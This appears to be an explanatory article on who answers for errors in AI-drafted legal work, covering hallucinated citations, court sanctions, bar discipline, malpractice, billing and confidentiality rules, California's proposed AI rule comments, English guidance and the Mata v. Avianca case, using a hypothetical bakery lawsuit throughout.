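# Who Is Accountable When AI-Drafted Legal Work Goes Wrong: Lawyers' Duties and Human Sign-Off

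## What does a lawyer answer for, and to whom?

Lawyers now use artificial intelligence to draft court briefs, contracts and letters of advice, and some of that work is wrong. The best-known errors are citations to court decisions that never existed. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text that is likely to follow from what came before it, so it can produce a plausible citation to a case that doesn't exist. Courts call these hallucinations. In the United States and in England, the lawyer who signs the document or gives the advice usually has to answer for the error, even if AI wrote the first draft.

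Public attention to the problem dates from June 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists rulings worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the database held 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill attributes 885 of the American entries to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers.

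### One brief, from prompt to filing

In a hypothetical case, a bakery sues its landlord in January 2026 over rot from a leaking roof. The landlord asks the court to dismiss the suit because the law gives tenants three years to sue and the roof first leaked in March 2021. The bakery's lawyers have two weeks to file an opposing brief.

The client, the bakery's owner, gives the firm the lease and a folder of emails. A junior lawyer uploads them to an AI drafting tool, along with the landlord's motion, and asks for a brief arguing that the three years began only in March 2023, when the owner found the rot. Within minutes the tool produces a twelve-page draft with twenty citations. The junior lawyer tidies the prose and sends it to the lawyer in charge of the case, who reads it for sense, rewrites the opening, signs it and files it through the court's website. A supervising partner, who oversees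 both lawyers and approved the tool last year, never opens the brief. The firm employs all three, sends the bill and buys the insurance. The software maker sold the firm a subscription and has had no contact with the bakery.

Nobody here has lied, and everybody has some reason to think that somebody else checked the citations.

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer appealed his client's sentence to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky. He had a staff member upload the trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool of the legal database Westlaw. He worked on the resulting draft for six hours, then filed it without properly checking the authorities. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that do not appear in the cited sources and two real decisions that the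 brief described wrongly.

In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration case before the federal appeals court for the western states, the firm had banned generative AI. Law graduates without licences wrote the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. The judges explained that court rules do not directly regulate how a lawyer produces a filing, so drafting this way broke no rule in itself. They located the two lawyers' violations in what the lawyers signed, filed and later told the court.

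### The kinds of error

The bakery's lawyers could go wrong in at least six ways, and some are far easier to notice than others.

| Kind of error | Invented example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | The brief contains a citation to *Harlow Bakeries v. Dunmore Properties*, which no court ever decided | A quick lookup of the name and number |
| False quotation | The cited decision is real, but the sentence in quotation marks is nowhere in it | A text search of the decision |
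| Misstated holding | The brief presents a real decision as a win for a tenant who sued late; the tenant lost | Reading the decision, often with legal judgment |
| Omitted contrary authority | The brief leaves out a ruling of the state's highest court that starts the three years at the first leak | Fresh research and legal judgment |
| Wrong fact | The brief dates the owner's first complaint to March 2023; her email is from March 2021 | Comparison with the client's papers |
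| Bad clause or advice | The firm uses the same tool for the bakery's next lease, and one clause makes the tenant pay for roof repairs | Judgment about what the client needs |

Even a quick lookup can mislead. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, so a checker who looks only at the number will pass the citation. A checker can also make the opposite mistake and treat a missing result as proof that a case was invented. In the paper's test material, 132 genuine citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a large free database of American decisions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two-thirds of them.

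The same researchers planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and measured what share of them AI systems could find using search tools. GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated holdings and only 52.8% of wrong page references. Liu and colleagues conclude that misstated holdings are the hardest errors to detect, but in their own figures the detection rate for wrong page references is much lower. Those errors are hard to catch because the official page numbers for many decisions are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for access. A lawyer with a subscription can check a page reference in a minute, but the subscription won't settle whether the decision really supports the argument.

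Some misstated holdings are obvious to anyone who opens the cited decision. The lawyer in *Farris* filed a brief claiming that an earlier court had reversed a longer sentence, when the court had upheld it. Other misstatements are harder to recognize. The Ninth Circuit warned that such errors may do the profession more harm in the long run than invented cases, because a quick look doesn't reveal them and some look just like weak legal reasoning. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observed for the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in that case had sixteen suspect quotations. The lawyer also got facts wrong, writing that the other side had never served a formal motion for sanctions when it had served one at least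 21 days before filing it.

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal tasks, has separate categories for errors of rank, such as relying on a local regulation to override a higher-ranking statute, and errors of detail, where the article number is right but the paragraph within it is wrong.

In mid-January 2026, Charlotin's database held 806 cases worldwide, according to the Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and State Bar discipline loom*. Of these, 611 involved fabricated material, 336 misrepresented holdings and 222 false quotations, with many cases in more than one group. The database includes only errors that judges noticed and wrote about, so it probably overstates the share that can be found by looking up a citation. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the public record contains only the lawyers who got caught. Omitted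 authority is nearly invisible in such a record because there is no citation to look up. A bad lease clause may reach a judge only years later, or never.

### Whom a lawyer serves

A licence to practise law lets its holder do work that the law closes to everyone else, such as representing another person in court. In the United States, each state licenses its own lawyers. The state's highest court usually makes the final decisions on conduct rules and discipline, and a state bar often does the daily work. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, while separate tribunals hear the most serious cases.

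The licence brings duties to both the client and the court. A lawyer is the client's agent, so what the lawyer files counts as the client's own act. If the bakery's lawyer misses the deadline, the bakery has missed it. A lawyer is also the client's fiduciary, which means the law obliges them to put the client's interests ahead of their own. The lawyer must be honest with the court about law and facts, even when honesty hurts the client. The preamble to the Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Professional Conduct* gives every lawyer a role in the justice system and a duty to the public alongside the work for clients, and attributes nearly every hard ethical problem to a conflict between the lawyer's duties to clients, duties to the legal system and personal interests.

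The ruling missing from the bakery's brief shows the conflict. It helps the landlord, so the bakery's owner would happily leave it out, but American conduct rules require a lawyer who knows of a directly adverse ruling from a controlling court to disclose it if the other side has not. If the tool left the ruling out and no one at the firm knew of it, the lawyers have not hidden anything, but they may well have failed in basic competence.

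### Four forms of accountability

**Court sanctions** come from the judge in the case, who may act at the opposing party's request or alone, by ordering the lawyer to explain. Judges can't depend on opponents to raise errors. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their answering brief. The judge must find that the lawyer broke a court rule or abused the court's process, but no one has to show that the client lost anything. In federal trial courts the usual basis is Rule 11, under which lawyers who sign a filing vouch that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts. The signing lawyer generally pays, sometimes together with the firm, as in *Mata*. In a rarer case, a federal judge in California fined a lawyer primarily for failing to supervise a colleague, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision*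 (2026).

The sums lawyers are ordered to pay are mostly modest. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000 among American entries that involve a lawyer and a dollar figure. Those figures mix fines, which go to the court, with orders to pay the other side's legal fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions over a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Clients can suffer too. The client in *Farris* had to wait while a new lawyer started his appeal briefs again.

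**Professional discipline** comes from the body that licenses the lawyer. A judge, a client or another lawyer can complain, and lawyers sometimes have to report themselves. In California, a court sanction of more than $1,000 in such a case triggers that duty, according to the Daily Journal. The regulator must show that the lawyer broke the conduct rules, but again, a client need not have lost money. The lawyer is personally accountable, and penalties range from a reprimand to loss of the right to practise.

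In 2026 the State Bar of California agreed on discipline with one lawyer and charged two more over AI citations, according to the Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations*. The first lawyer, who had denied that AI caused the errors, received a one-year suspension, stayed after 30 days, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. In one set of charges, the State Bar alleges that a personal injury lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that did not exist, did not contain the quoted words, or did not support the argument. The charging document groups all three under "fabricated legal authority", so a lawyer who misquotes a real case cannot count on the regulator treating it as a lesser matter. Partners can also be held accountable, since the State Bar has told lawyers with managerial authority to put policies, training and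 oversight in place for AI use.

Sanctions and discipline overlap when a federal court suspends a lawyer from practising before it. Federal courts keep their own lists of lawyers who may appear before them, and the six-month suspension in *LNU* barred the two lawyers only from the Ninth Circuit, without affecting their California licences.

**A malpractice claim** belongs to the client, who must prove that the lawyer owed a duty of care, that the work fell below what a reasonably competent lawyer would have done, and that the failure caused a loss. The lawyer and the firm pay, often through an insurer. The need to prove causation separates this claim from the two above. Suppose the judge spots the invented *Harlow Bakeries* decision, but the bakery had sued too late anyway. The lawyer may face a fine and a complaint to the state bar, while the bakery struggles to show that it would have won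 without the fake citation. In the lease example, the bakery pays for a new roof and has a plausible claim against the firm, but there is no court filing for a judge to punish.

**Loss of fees and clients** requires the least proof. A client can dismiss a lawyer without proving anything and can dispute the bill. Courts can also remove lawyers or deny them payment. The Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer in *Farris* and refused him payment from public funds for the appeal. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 a judge removed all four lawyers in a Mississippi dispute, from both sides, and barred the two from out of state from her district for two years. A sanction can also hurt a lawyer's standing in other courts. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a Massachusetts judge who refused to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case, partly because a federal judge in Wyoming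 had sanctioned the lawyer the year before over eight invented decisions.

### Why the software does not answer

None of the four forms applies to the drafting tool. It has no licence that a regulator could suspend and no money that a judge could order it to pay. The bakery cannot sue it because the law does not treat a program as a person.

In a New York criminal case, the defendant, Bradley Heppner, discussed his defence with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and later gave the resulting documents to his lawyers. He argued that attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer secret, protected them. Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed, partly because Claude is not an attorney (Debevoise, *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected*, 2026). He wrote that privilege requires a relationship with "a licensed professional who owes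 fiduciary duties and is subject to ..." (quoted in Daily Journal, *The illusion of the confidant*).

The law firm ZwillGen adds an argument about loyalty. Training, checklists and monitoring can support careful work, whether a person or a machine does it. Loyalty is harder to check from outside, because a client who reviews the results cannot easily tell whose interests shaped them. It therefore depends on someone the law requires to put the client's interests ahead of their own. This argument would mostly still hold if better software reduced the need for lawyers to proofread.

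The company that makes the tool is a legal person, and a firm or a client can sue it, but it holds no licence to practise law and its name is not on the bakery's brief.

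## What must a lawyer do before relying on an AI draft?

Somebody at the firm should have checked the bakery's brief after the drafting tool returned it and before the lead lawyer signed it. For the details, American lawyers usually start with Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, issued in July 2024. It was the committee's first opinion on generative AI. The ABA writes the Model Rules, the template that states adopt with changes, and the committee interprets those rules. The opinion isn't binding, so a state court or regulator can take a different view.

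The committee considered what each of lawyers' existing duties requires when a drafting tool can make things up. State bars have often done the same. The National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 explains how existing obligations apply to generative AI and agentic tools, without creating new ones. Agentic tools plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

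### How much checking is enough?

Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, which is the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. The ABA committee concluded that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool they use can and can't do. They don't have to become experts, but they must keep their understanding current as the tools change. They must also check the output, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

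The committee illustrated this sliding scale with contract review. Suppose a client is buying a chain of bakeries and the lawyer uses an AI tool to summarize its 400 leases. The lawyer may not have to read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those documents in full, comparing them with the summaries and finding no inaccuracies. The committee thought a lawyer might need to check less when using a tool built for legal work, or when using AI for a narrow task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with the tool gives good reason to trust it.

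The committee gave no figure for the size of the test set or for the error rate a lawyer may tolerate, and how much a clean sample proves is a statistical question. A test can also mislead if the vendor changes the underlying model afterward, or if a dozen of the 400 leases come from another state and use a form that was absent from the test set. The allowance for legal tools also needs care, because the lawyer in *Farris* drafted with one, CoCounsel, and still filed false quotations. One case can't establish an error rate, but it is a reason to check the output even when the tool was built for lawyers.

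The committee added that the lawyer remains "fully responsible for the work", whatever level of review they choose. Not every error is misconduct, though, because competence is a standard of reasonable care. A lawyer who tested the tool sensibly and still missed a clause in lease 312 may well have complied with Rule 1.1. But the lawyer can't blame the software, and will have to defend the decision to sample if the client complains.

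Lawyers may not rely on a tool alone to advise a client, negotiate a claim or do anything else that calls for their personal judgment.

The committee also thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use generative AI to do certain tasks competently, much as a lawyer who cannot use email would now struggle to serve clients. A lawyer who missed the adverse ruling of the state's highest court while researching by hand would then find it harder to call that research thorough if an AI search would have found the ruling.

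### Papers for a judge

The committee gave lawyers much less discretion over court filings. Before submitting anything, lawyers must review the AI's output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. The committee did not offer the option of checking only a sample. For the bakery's brief, besides looking up twenty citations, somebody would have to read the decisions, find the ruling that the tool left out, and notice that the owner's first complaint about the roof dates from March 2021.

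Model Rule 3.3 forbids *knowingly* making a false statement to a court, but a lawyer who does so unknowingly can still breach other rules. The duty of competence still applies, and the committee took the view that even an unintentional misstatement to a court can involve misrepresentation under Rule 8.4(c). Some judges also have their own certification rules for AI use, which lawyers have to look up.

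The partner who never opened the bakery's brief has duties too. Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff follow them. That includes training people in how the tools work and how they fail. When an outside company supplies the tool, the committee expects the firm to vet that company as it would any contractor, for example by asking how secure its systems are and what it promises about confidentiality. Approving the tool last year was only the partner's first step in meeting these duties. Whether a court would punish the partner for someone else's filing is a separate question.

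### What may go into the tool

To get the draft, the junior lawyer uploaded the lease and a folder of the owner's emails. Model Rule 1.6 generally forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's matter without the client's informed consent. The ABA committee worried most about self-learning tools, which train on users' inputs and could therefore reveal one client's facts in an answer to somebody else, even a colleague at the same firm who doesn't know where the information came from. Before putting client information into such a tool, a lawyer must explain the risk to that particular client and get informed consent. A stock sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers should also read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or get help from somebody who has.

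The State Bar of California's advisory *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a version from November 2023. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), sent to the State Bar's board, includes marked-up text showing that the old version told lawyers to anonymise client information before entering it. The new version drops that instruction. Under it, lawyers must keep confidential information out of any product that may present material risks to confidentiality or security, unless the client gives informed consent. They must also look beyond the vendor's general marketing assurances. The change suits drafting tools that need the client's real papers, but it makes it more important for lawyers to read the vendor's terms.

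*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed Florida opinion under which lawyers should warn clients that prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside AI provider may not be privileged. Bradley Heppner lost a privilege claim in New York after discussing his defence with Claude.

### What to tell the client

The ABA committee did not require the firm to tell the bakery's owner about every use of AI. A lawyer must disclose it if the client asks, if the client's instructions to outside lawyers require it, if it is relevant to the fee, or if the output will influence a significant decision. If the firm uses an AI tool to estimate the bakery's chance of winning and then advises a settlement, the owner would want to know that the estimate came from the tool. The firm does not need to tell her that it used AI to tidy the prose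 of a letter.

California's Practical Guidance requires lawyers to *consider* telling clients that they intend to use AI, how they will use it, and its risks and benefits. It suggests that disclosure may be appropriate where AI materially affects how decisions are made, and it calls for the client to understand who is giving the legal advice. Lawyers must therefore consider disclosure in more cases than under the ABA's guidance, but they have more freedom to decide whether to disclose.

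### What the client may be charged

Model Rule 1.5 requires fees to be reasonable. In the ABA committee's example, a lawyer spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool to draft a pleading, the document that sets out a party's case. The lawyer may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft for accuracy and completeness, but not for the hours that drafting by hand would have taken. At a hypothetical $400 an hour, a brief that took ten hours to draft by hand would have cost the bakery $4,000. If the lawyer instead spends 15 minutes prompting the tool and three hours reviewing the draft, the firm may bill 3.25 hours, or $1,300.

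The rule also applies to fixed fees. The committee warned that if AI makes the work much faster, charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable. Lawyers generally may not charge a client for learning to use a tool that they will use regularly for other clients, unless the client asked for that particular tool. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the New York State Bar Association has similarly told lawyers not to bill for time saved or for time spent learning a new AI tool.

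Mohebbi and Brewer explain that California's new guidance treats a subscription to a general drafting or research tool as overhead, like the office library, so the firm absorbs the cost. The firm may pass on the cost of a tool that charges per use, or of a system built for one case, if the fee agreement clearly discloses this and the charge reflects the actual cost. A markup requires the client's informed written consent. The guidance also encourages lawyers to consider flat fees, competitively priced to reflect the time saved.

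These rules affect how carefully people check AI drafts. Under hourly billing, review is now most of what a firm can charge for, so the firm has a financial reason to be thorough, perhaps more thorough than the client would like. Under a flat fee, every hour of review reduces the firm's profit.

### California tries to write it down

Lawyers can easily ignore an advisory opinion. In a letter sent on 22 August 2025, the Supreme Court of California directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles of its 2023 guidance into the official comments on the rules. The court also asked it to consider further guidance on new developments, including agentic tools.

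In March 2026, the California State Bar's ethics committee, COPRAC, proposed draft comments on six rules. The most contested comment, on competence, would require a lawyer using technology to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. People took this to mean that lawyers must check everything the AI produces, as in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026).

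Read literally, that sentence requires the same verification for every use of AI output. A lawyer who asked a chatbot for ten lines of argument and used one in planning a hearing would have to verify it as independently as a citation in a brief. In the contract example, testing the tool on a sample might not be enough, because the summaries of the remaining leases are output too. An article in the Daily Journal, *How California's strict AI rules threaten access to justice for public defenders*, warned that if other states followed, the rules would in practice end the use of AI to expand access to justice. It argued that offices with too many clients and too few lawyers benefit from AI only if a lawyer can review some of its work lightly.

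COPRAC revised the drafts in June after the first round of public comments. The State Bar of California's two notices, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), summarise both versions.

| Rule | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Competence | Independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment on any output | Exercise professional judgment over all aspects of use, including inputs and outputs; verify any authority cited to a client or another party |
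| 1.4 Communication | Inform the client whenever AI use poses a significant risk or materially affects the scope, cost, manner or decision-making of the work | Keep evaluating what the client should be told, given the facts and circumstances |
| 1.6 Confidentiality | Exposing information to a tool "reveals" it if that creates a *material* risk of improper use | The risk must be *substantial*; factors include data retention, model training, security and outside access |
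| 3.3 Candour to courts | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, with none fabricated, misstated or taken out of context | Unchanged |
| 5.1 and 5.3 Supervision | Managers make reasonable efforts to set AI policies; lawyers instruct and supervise nonlawyer staff on technology | Unchanged |

The June version was softer in one way, since it let a lawyer use professional judgment to decide that a low-stakes output needs only a glance. But Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) fairly described the competence requirements as broader, because the duty now includes what lawyers put into the tool and the phrase "all aspects" covers a lot. The new sentence on authorities matters for work that no judge sees. If the firm's letter of advice to the bakery's owner cites an invented decision, the June competence comment applies, but the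 draft candour comment doesn't, because the letter never goes to court.

COPRAC weakened its proposed disclosure rule in June, replacing the March draft's test for when lawyers must speak to the client with an instruction to keep considering whether they should. Morris (2026), a Los Angeles lawyer writing in a personal capacity, objected in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* that without a specific trigger, some lawyers will disclose every routine use out of caution and others will disclose nothing. Morris proposed restoring a test close to March's and adding that routine use under a lawyer's direction needs no separate disclosure.

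The State Bar has since opened a third round of public comment, with a deadline of 12 January 2027 according to its *Public Comment* page. The state Supreme Court would then need to adopt any change to the rules. Even an adopted comment on a rule would have limited force, because under California's Rule 1.0 such comments are guidance on how to read the rules and can't themselves be a basis for discipline. That weakens the Daily Journal article's description of the package as an attempt to turn guidance into enforceable disciplinary rules, though a regulator would surely quote the comment when arguing that a lawyer had breached the rule it accompanies.

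Governor Gavin Newsom has signed California's Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven days before the comment period closes. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) lists the bill's main requirements for lawyers. They may use generative AI for assistance but may not delegate the practice of law to it. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and make reasonable efforts to correct errors in what they use. They must keep confidential and other nonpublic information out of generative AI systems, which the law firm Holland & Knight thinks might rule out some public consumer tools. For court papers, the bill also requires personal verification of every citation, which changes what a signature certifies.

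For ordinary work, the statute is now close to Opinion 512, with "reasonable" taking the place of the sliding scale. If the June wording survives, a lawyer will have to work out how the statute's requirement of reasonable steps fits with the requirement of professional judgment over all aspects of use. Morris asked COPRAC to add a comment explaining how the two relate and stating that complying with a specific outside requirement doesn't necessarily satisfy a lawyer's broader duties.

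### When nobody reads each step

This guidance is easiest to apply to a tool that takes a request and returns a draft. Suppose the bakery's firm had used an agent instead, and somebody told it to defeat the landlord's motion. The agent searches the folder of emails, sorts them by relevance, researches the time limit, drafts, checks its citations and redrafts. Early on, it sorts the owner's email of March 2021 into a pile of routine maintenance messages and never opens that pile again. The brief that reaches the lead lawyer quotes twenty real decisions accurately but contains a false date.

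Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, complained that COPRAC's proposals never mention "agentic AI", although the state Supreme Court had raised the subject by name. Stephens argues that a duty to verify "output" could cover either the final document or every intermediate decision. A lawyer who checks only the final document will miss errors in steps that nobody saw, while one who checks every decision has to redo the work by hand, which defeats the purpose of using the agent. If the text stays unchanged, Stephens warns, firms that practise in several states may apply California's limits everywhere because one set of tools is cheaper to run than several, and other lawyers may ignore the rules.

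Stephens works for Steno, which sells services to lawyers, and in July was still quoting the March wording that COPRAC had replaced in June. The objection still holds. If anything, the June phrase "all aspects" makes the strict reading easier to reach. Morris, who supports the June draft overall, also warned that the phrase, read literally, could require lawyers to reconstruct hidden computations they cannot meaningfully inspect, but added that reviewing only the endpoint may be too little for a high-risk autonomous workflow.

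California's Practical Guidance, which the State Bar's board approved in May, also covers AI agents. Under it, lawyers must not let a system file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf by itself. They also must not let it send client information out of the firm without safeguards and human review. They must limit what it can reach in the firm's email and files, and supervise it more closely the more autonomy it has. The bakery's agent would have complied with all these limits, which are useful but don't settle how much of an agent's work a lawyer must read.

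Morris would make review proportionate to risk. A lawyer would exercise judgment over the *material* aspects of the tool's use, including its recommendations, decisions and actions. The closeness of review would depend on the importance of the task, the system's autonomy and access, how easily a person can trace its sources, whether anyone outside the firm will rely on the result, and the likely consequences of an error. Firms might require human approval before any filing, advice, important outside message or irreversible step. Individual lawyers could reasonably rely on tools the firm has approved unless they see warning signs, while managers would be accountable for choosing, configuring and monitoring those tools.

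This comes close to Opinion 512 with the factors spelled out, and lawyers already work this way with people. The lead lawyer doesn't reread every email that a junior colleague has sorted, and the conduct rules require only reasonable supervision. But somebody has to decide what is material before knowing where the error is. Sorting the bakery's emails is clerical work unless one of them fixes the date that decides the case. A junior lawyer might notice that halfway through and tell the lead lawyer. A firm using an agent needs some substitute, such as a list of what the agent set aside and a person who reads it. The reliance Morris would allow individual lawyers could also leave nobody reading that list, because the lead lawyer could say that the firm had approved the tool, and the managers could say that they had configured it properly.

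Florida's draft opinion is blunter, saying that agents should never take depositions (the formal questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's judgment. Robert reports that it also covers apparently harmless uses. An agent that manages a lawyer's calendar may also read email, record meetings, notify invitees and draft agendas, each with its own risks. Clients should know when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. A committee of the Florida Bar's board was due to vote on the draft in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote probably in the spring.

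A ban by type of task is much easier to follow than a list of factors, but it only covers the tasks it names. A ban on agents taking depositions or negotiating, for example, would not cover an agent that drafts a brief for a lawyer to review.

Other bodies are still choosing their approach. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, cover "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act" under a separate heading from the supervision of staff, vendors and automated systems. A committee of the separate New York City Bar wants a national AI framework written into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. That would go further than COPRAC's drafts, which would change only the comments on California's rules.

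### The English texts

English lawyers work under more general rules. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's Code of Conduct requires solicitors to provide a competent service and not to mislead the court, and solicitors who supervise others remain accountable for the work carried out through them. These duties apply whatever tool is used. In a November 2023 report on AI, the regulator warned that language models can produce "highly plausible but incorrect results". The Bar Standards Board's Handbook makes barristers personally responsible for their own work and requires them to use their own professional judgment and be able to justify their decisions.

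The most practical advice to barristers comes from the Bar Council, which represents but does not regulate them. It published guidance on generative AI in January 2024 and revised it in November 2025. The Council sees nothing inherently improper in using reliable AI tools, provided that barristers understand them and use them responsibly. Barristers must verify what the tools produce and keep proper procedures for doing so. The 2024 text described even inadvertently misleading a court as incompetent and grossly negligent.

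The Bar Council gives barristers less help than the ABA gives lawyers in deciding when a lighter check will do. It has no equivalent of the ABA's contract example, perhaps because barristers spend more of their time on advocacy and written opinions than on reviewing hundreds of leases. On confidentiality, the Council told barristers to be extremely careful not to share privileged or confidential material with AI systems, while the ABA committee concentrated on when the client can consent. In June 2025, in a judgment on invented citations, *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court concluded that guidance alone was not enough and called on leaders of the profession to take practical measures.

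The Solicitors Regulation Authority has also had to decide how much an AI system may do without a lawyer reading each step. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The system may not propose case law, which the regulator regards as a high-risk area for language models. It needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors are accountable for what it produces.

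## What happens to a lawyer who signs a filing with invented authorities?

Suppose the bakery's lead lawyer filed the brief with the invented case, *Harlow Bakeries v. Dunmore Properties*, still in it. The judge's clerk searches for the decision, finds nothing and tells the judge. What the judge may do next depends on which of her powers she uses and, in some parts of the country, on whether the lawyer was dishonest or careless.

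### The judge's powers

In a federal trial court, the judge will probably start with Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion and similar paper. Anyone who signs the paper, files it or later argues from it certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing the law. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that they aren't filing it to harass or delay.

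A weak argument can satisfy this rule, but not if it rests on an invented case like *Harlow Bakeries*. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reasoned that an invented opinion is not existing law and does not support an argument for changing it. He also stressed that the duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false can break the rule by not correcting it.

The landlord's lawyers can ask for sanctions, but they must serve their motion on the bakery's firm and wait 21 days before filing it. If the firm withdraws or corrects the brief in that time, they can't file the motion. The judge can also order the lawyer, without a motion, to "show cause", meaning explain why the filing did not break the rule. That order comes with no 21-day grace period. Opponents who spot an invented authority often have a reply brief due before the 21 days are up, and may tell the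 judge in the reply, as Avianca's lawyers did.

A Rule 11 penalty may go no further than needed to deter this lawyer, or others in the same position, from doing the same thing again. Within that limit, the judge can strike the brief, reprimand the lawyer, order training, impose a fine payable to the court or refer the lawyer to the state bar. She can use the rule to make the lawyer pay the landlord's legal fees only if the landlord's side has asked by motion. She can't fine the bakery for its lawyers' bad legal arguments, because the rule doesn't allow such fines against clients who have a lawyer. The law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

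Judges also have an inherent power to control the lawyers who appear before them. They can generally use it only when a lawyer has acted in bad faith, but it covers conduct that Rule 11 doesn't, such as motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A narrower power comes from a statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, which lets a judge charge a lawyer for the extra costs of multiplying the proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Castel declined to use it in *Mata* because the fake cases had caused several kinds of harm, but not delay.

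Rule 11 applies only in federal trial courts. Federal appeals courts use their inherent power and their own rules on frivolous appeals and lawyers' conduct, and state courts apply state rules.

### Carelessness or bad faith

Federal courts disagree about how blameworthy a lawyer must be for a judge to impose Rule 11 sanctions without a motion from the opponent. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, requires subjective bad faith. It compares these sanctions to contempt of court, and it worries that lawyers who have had no 21-day chance to withdraw a filing will argue too timidly for their clients. If the opponent files a motion after the 21 days, an objectively unreasonable filing is enough, even if the lawyer sincerely believed it was sound. The First Circuit, which includes Massachusetts, rejected the bad-faith requirement in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005), so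 a judge there can sanction a careless misstatement without a motion.

If the bakery's lead lawyer had looked up fifteen of the twenty citations, run out of time and trusted the rest, that would have been unreasonable but hard to call dishonest. A judge in Boston could impose a Rule 11 sanction on her own initiative, but a judge in Manhattan probably could not unless the lawyer went on to defend the invented case.

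The difference matters less for a lawyer who checks nothing. Castel held that signing a brief after making no inquiry is itself bad faith. A lead lawyer who signed the bakery's brief without opening a single case would risk sanctions in either city.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about thirty years' experience, almost all of it in state courts, researched and wrote Mata's response. He wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it.

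Their firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a "super search engine". He asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, then asked for case law and more cases. ChatGPT made up the cases, and he had only excerpts of them. He later admitted that he had looked for the full text of the main decision, *Varghese*, and failed to find it, though his testimony left it unclear whether he looked before the first filing.

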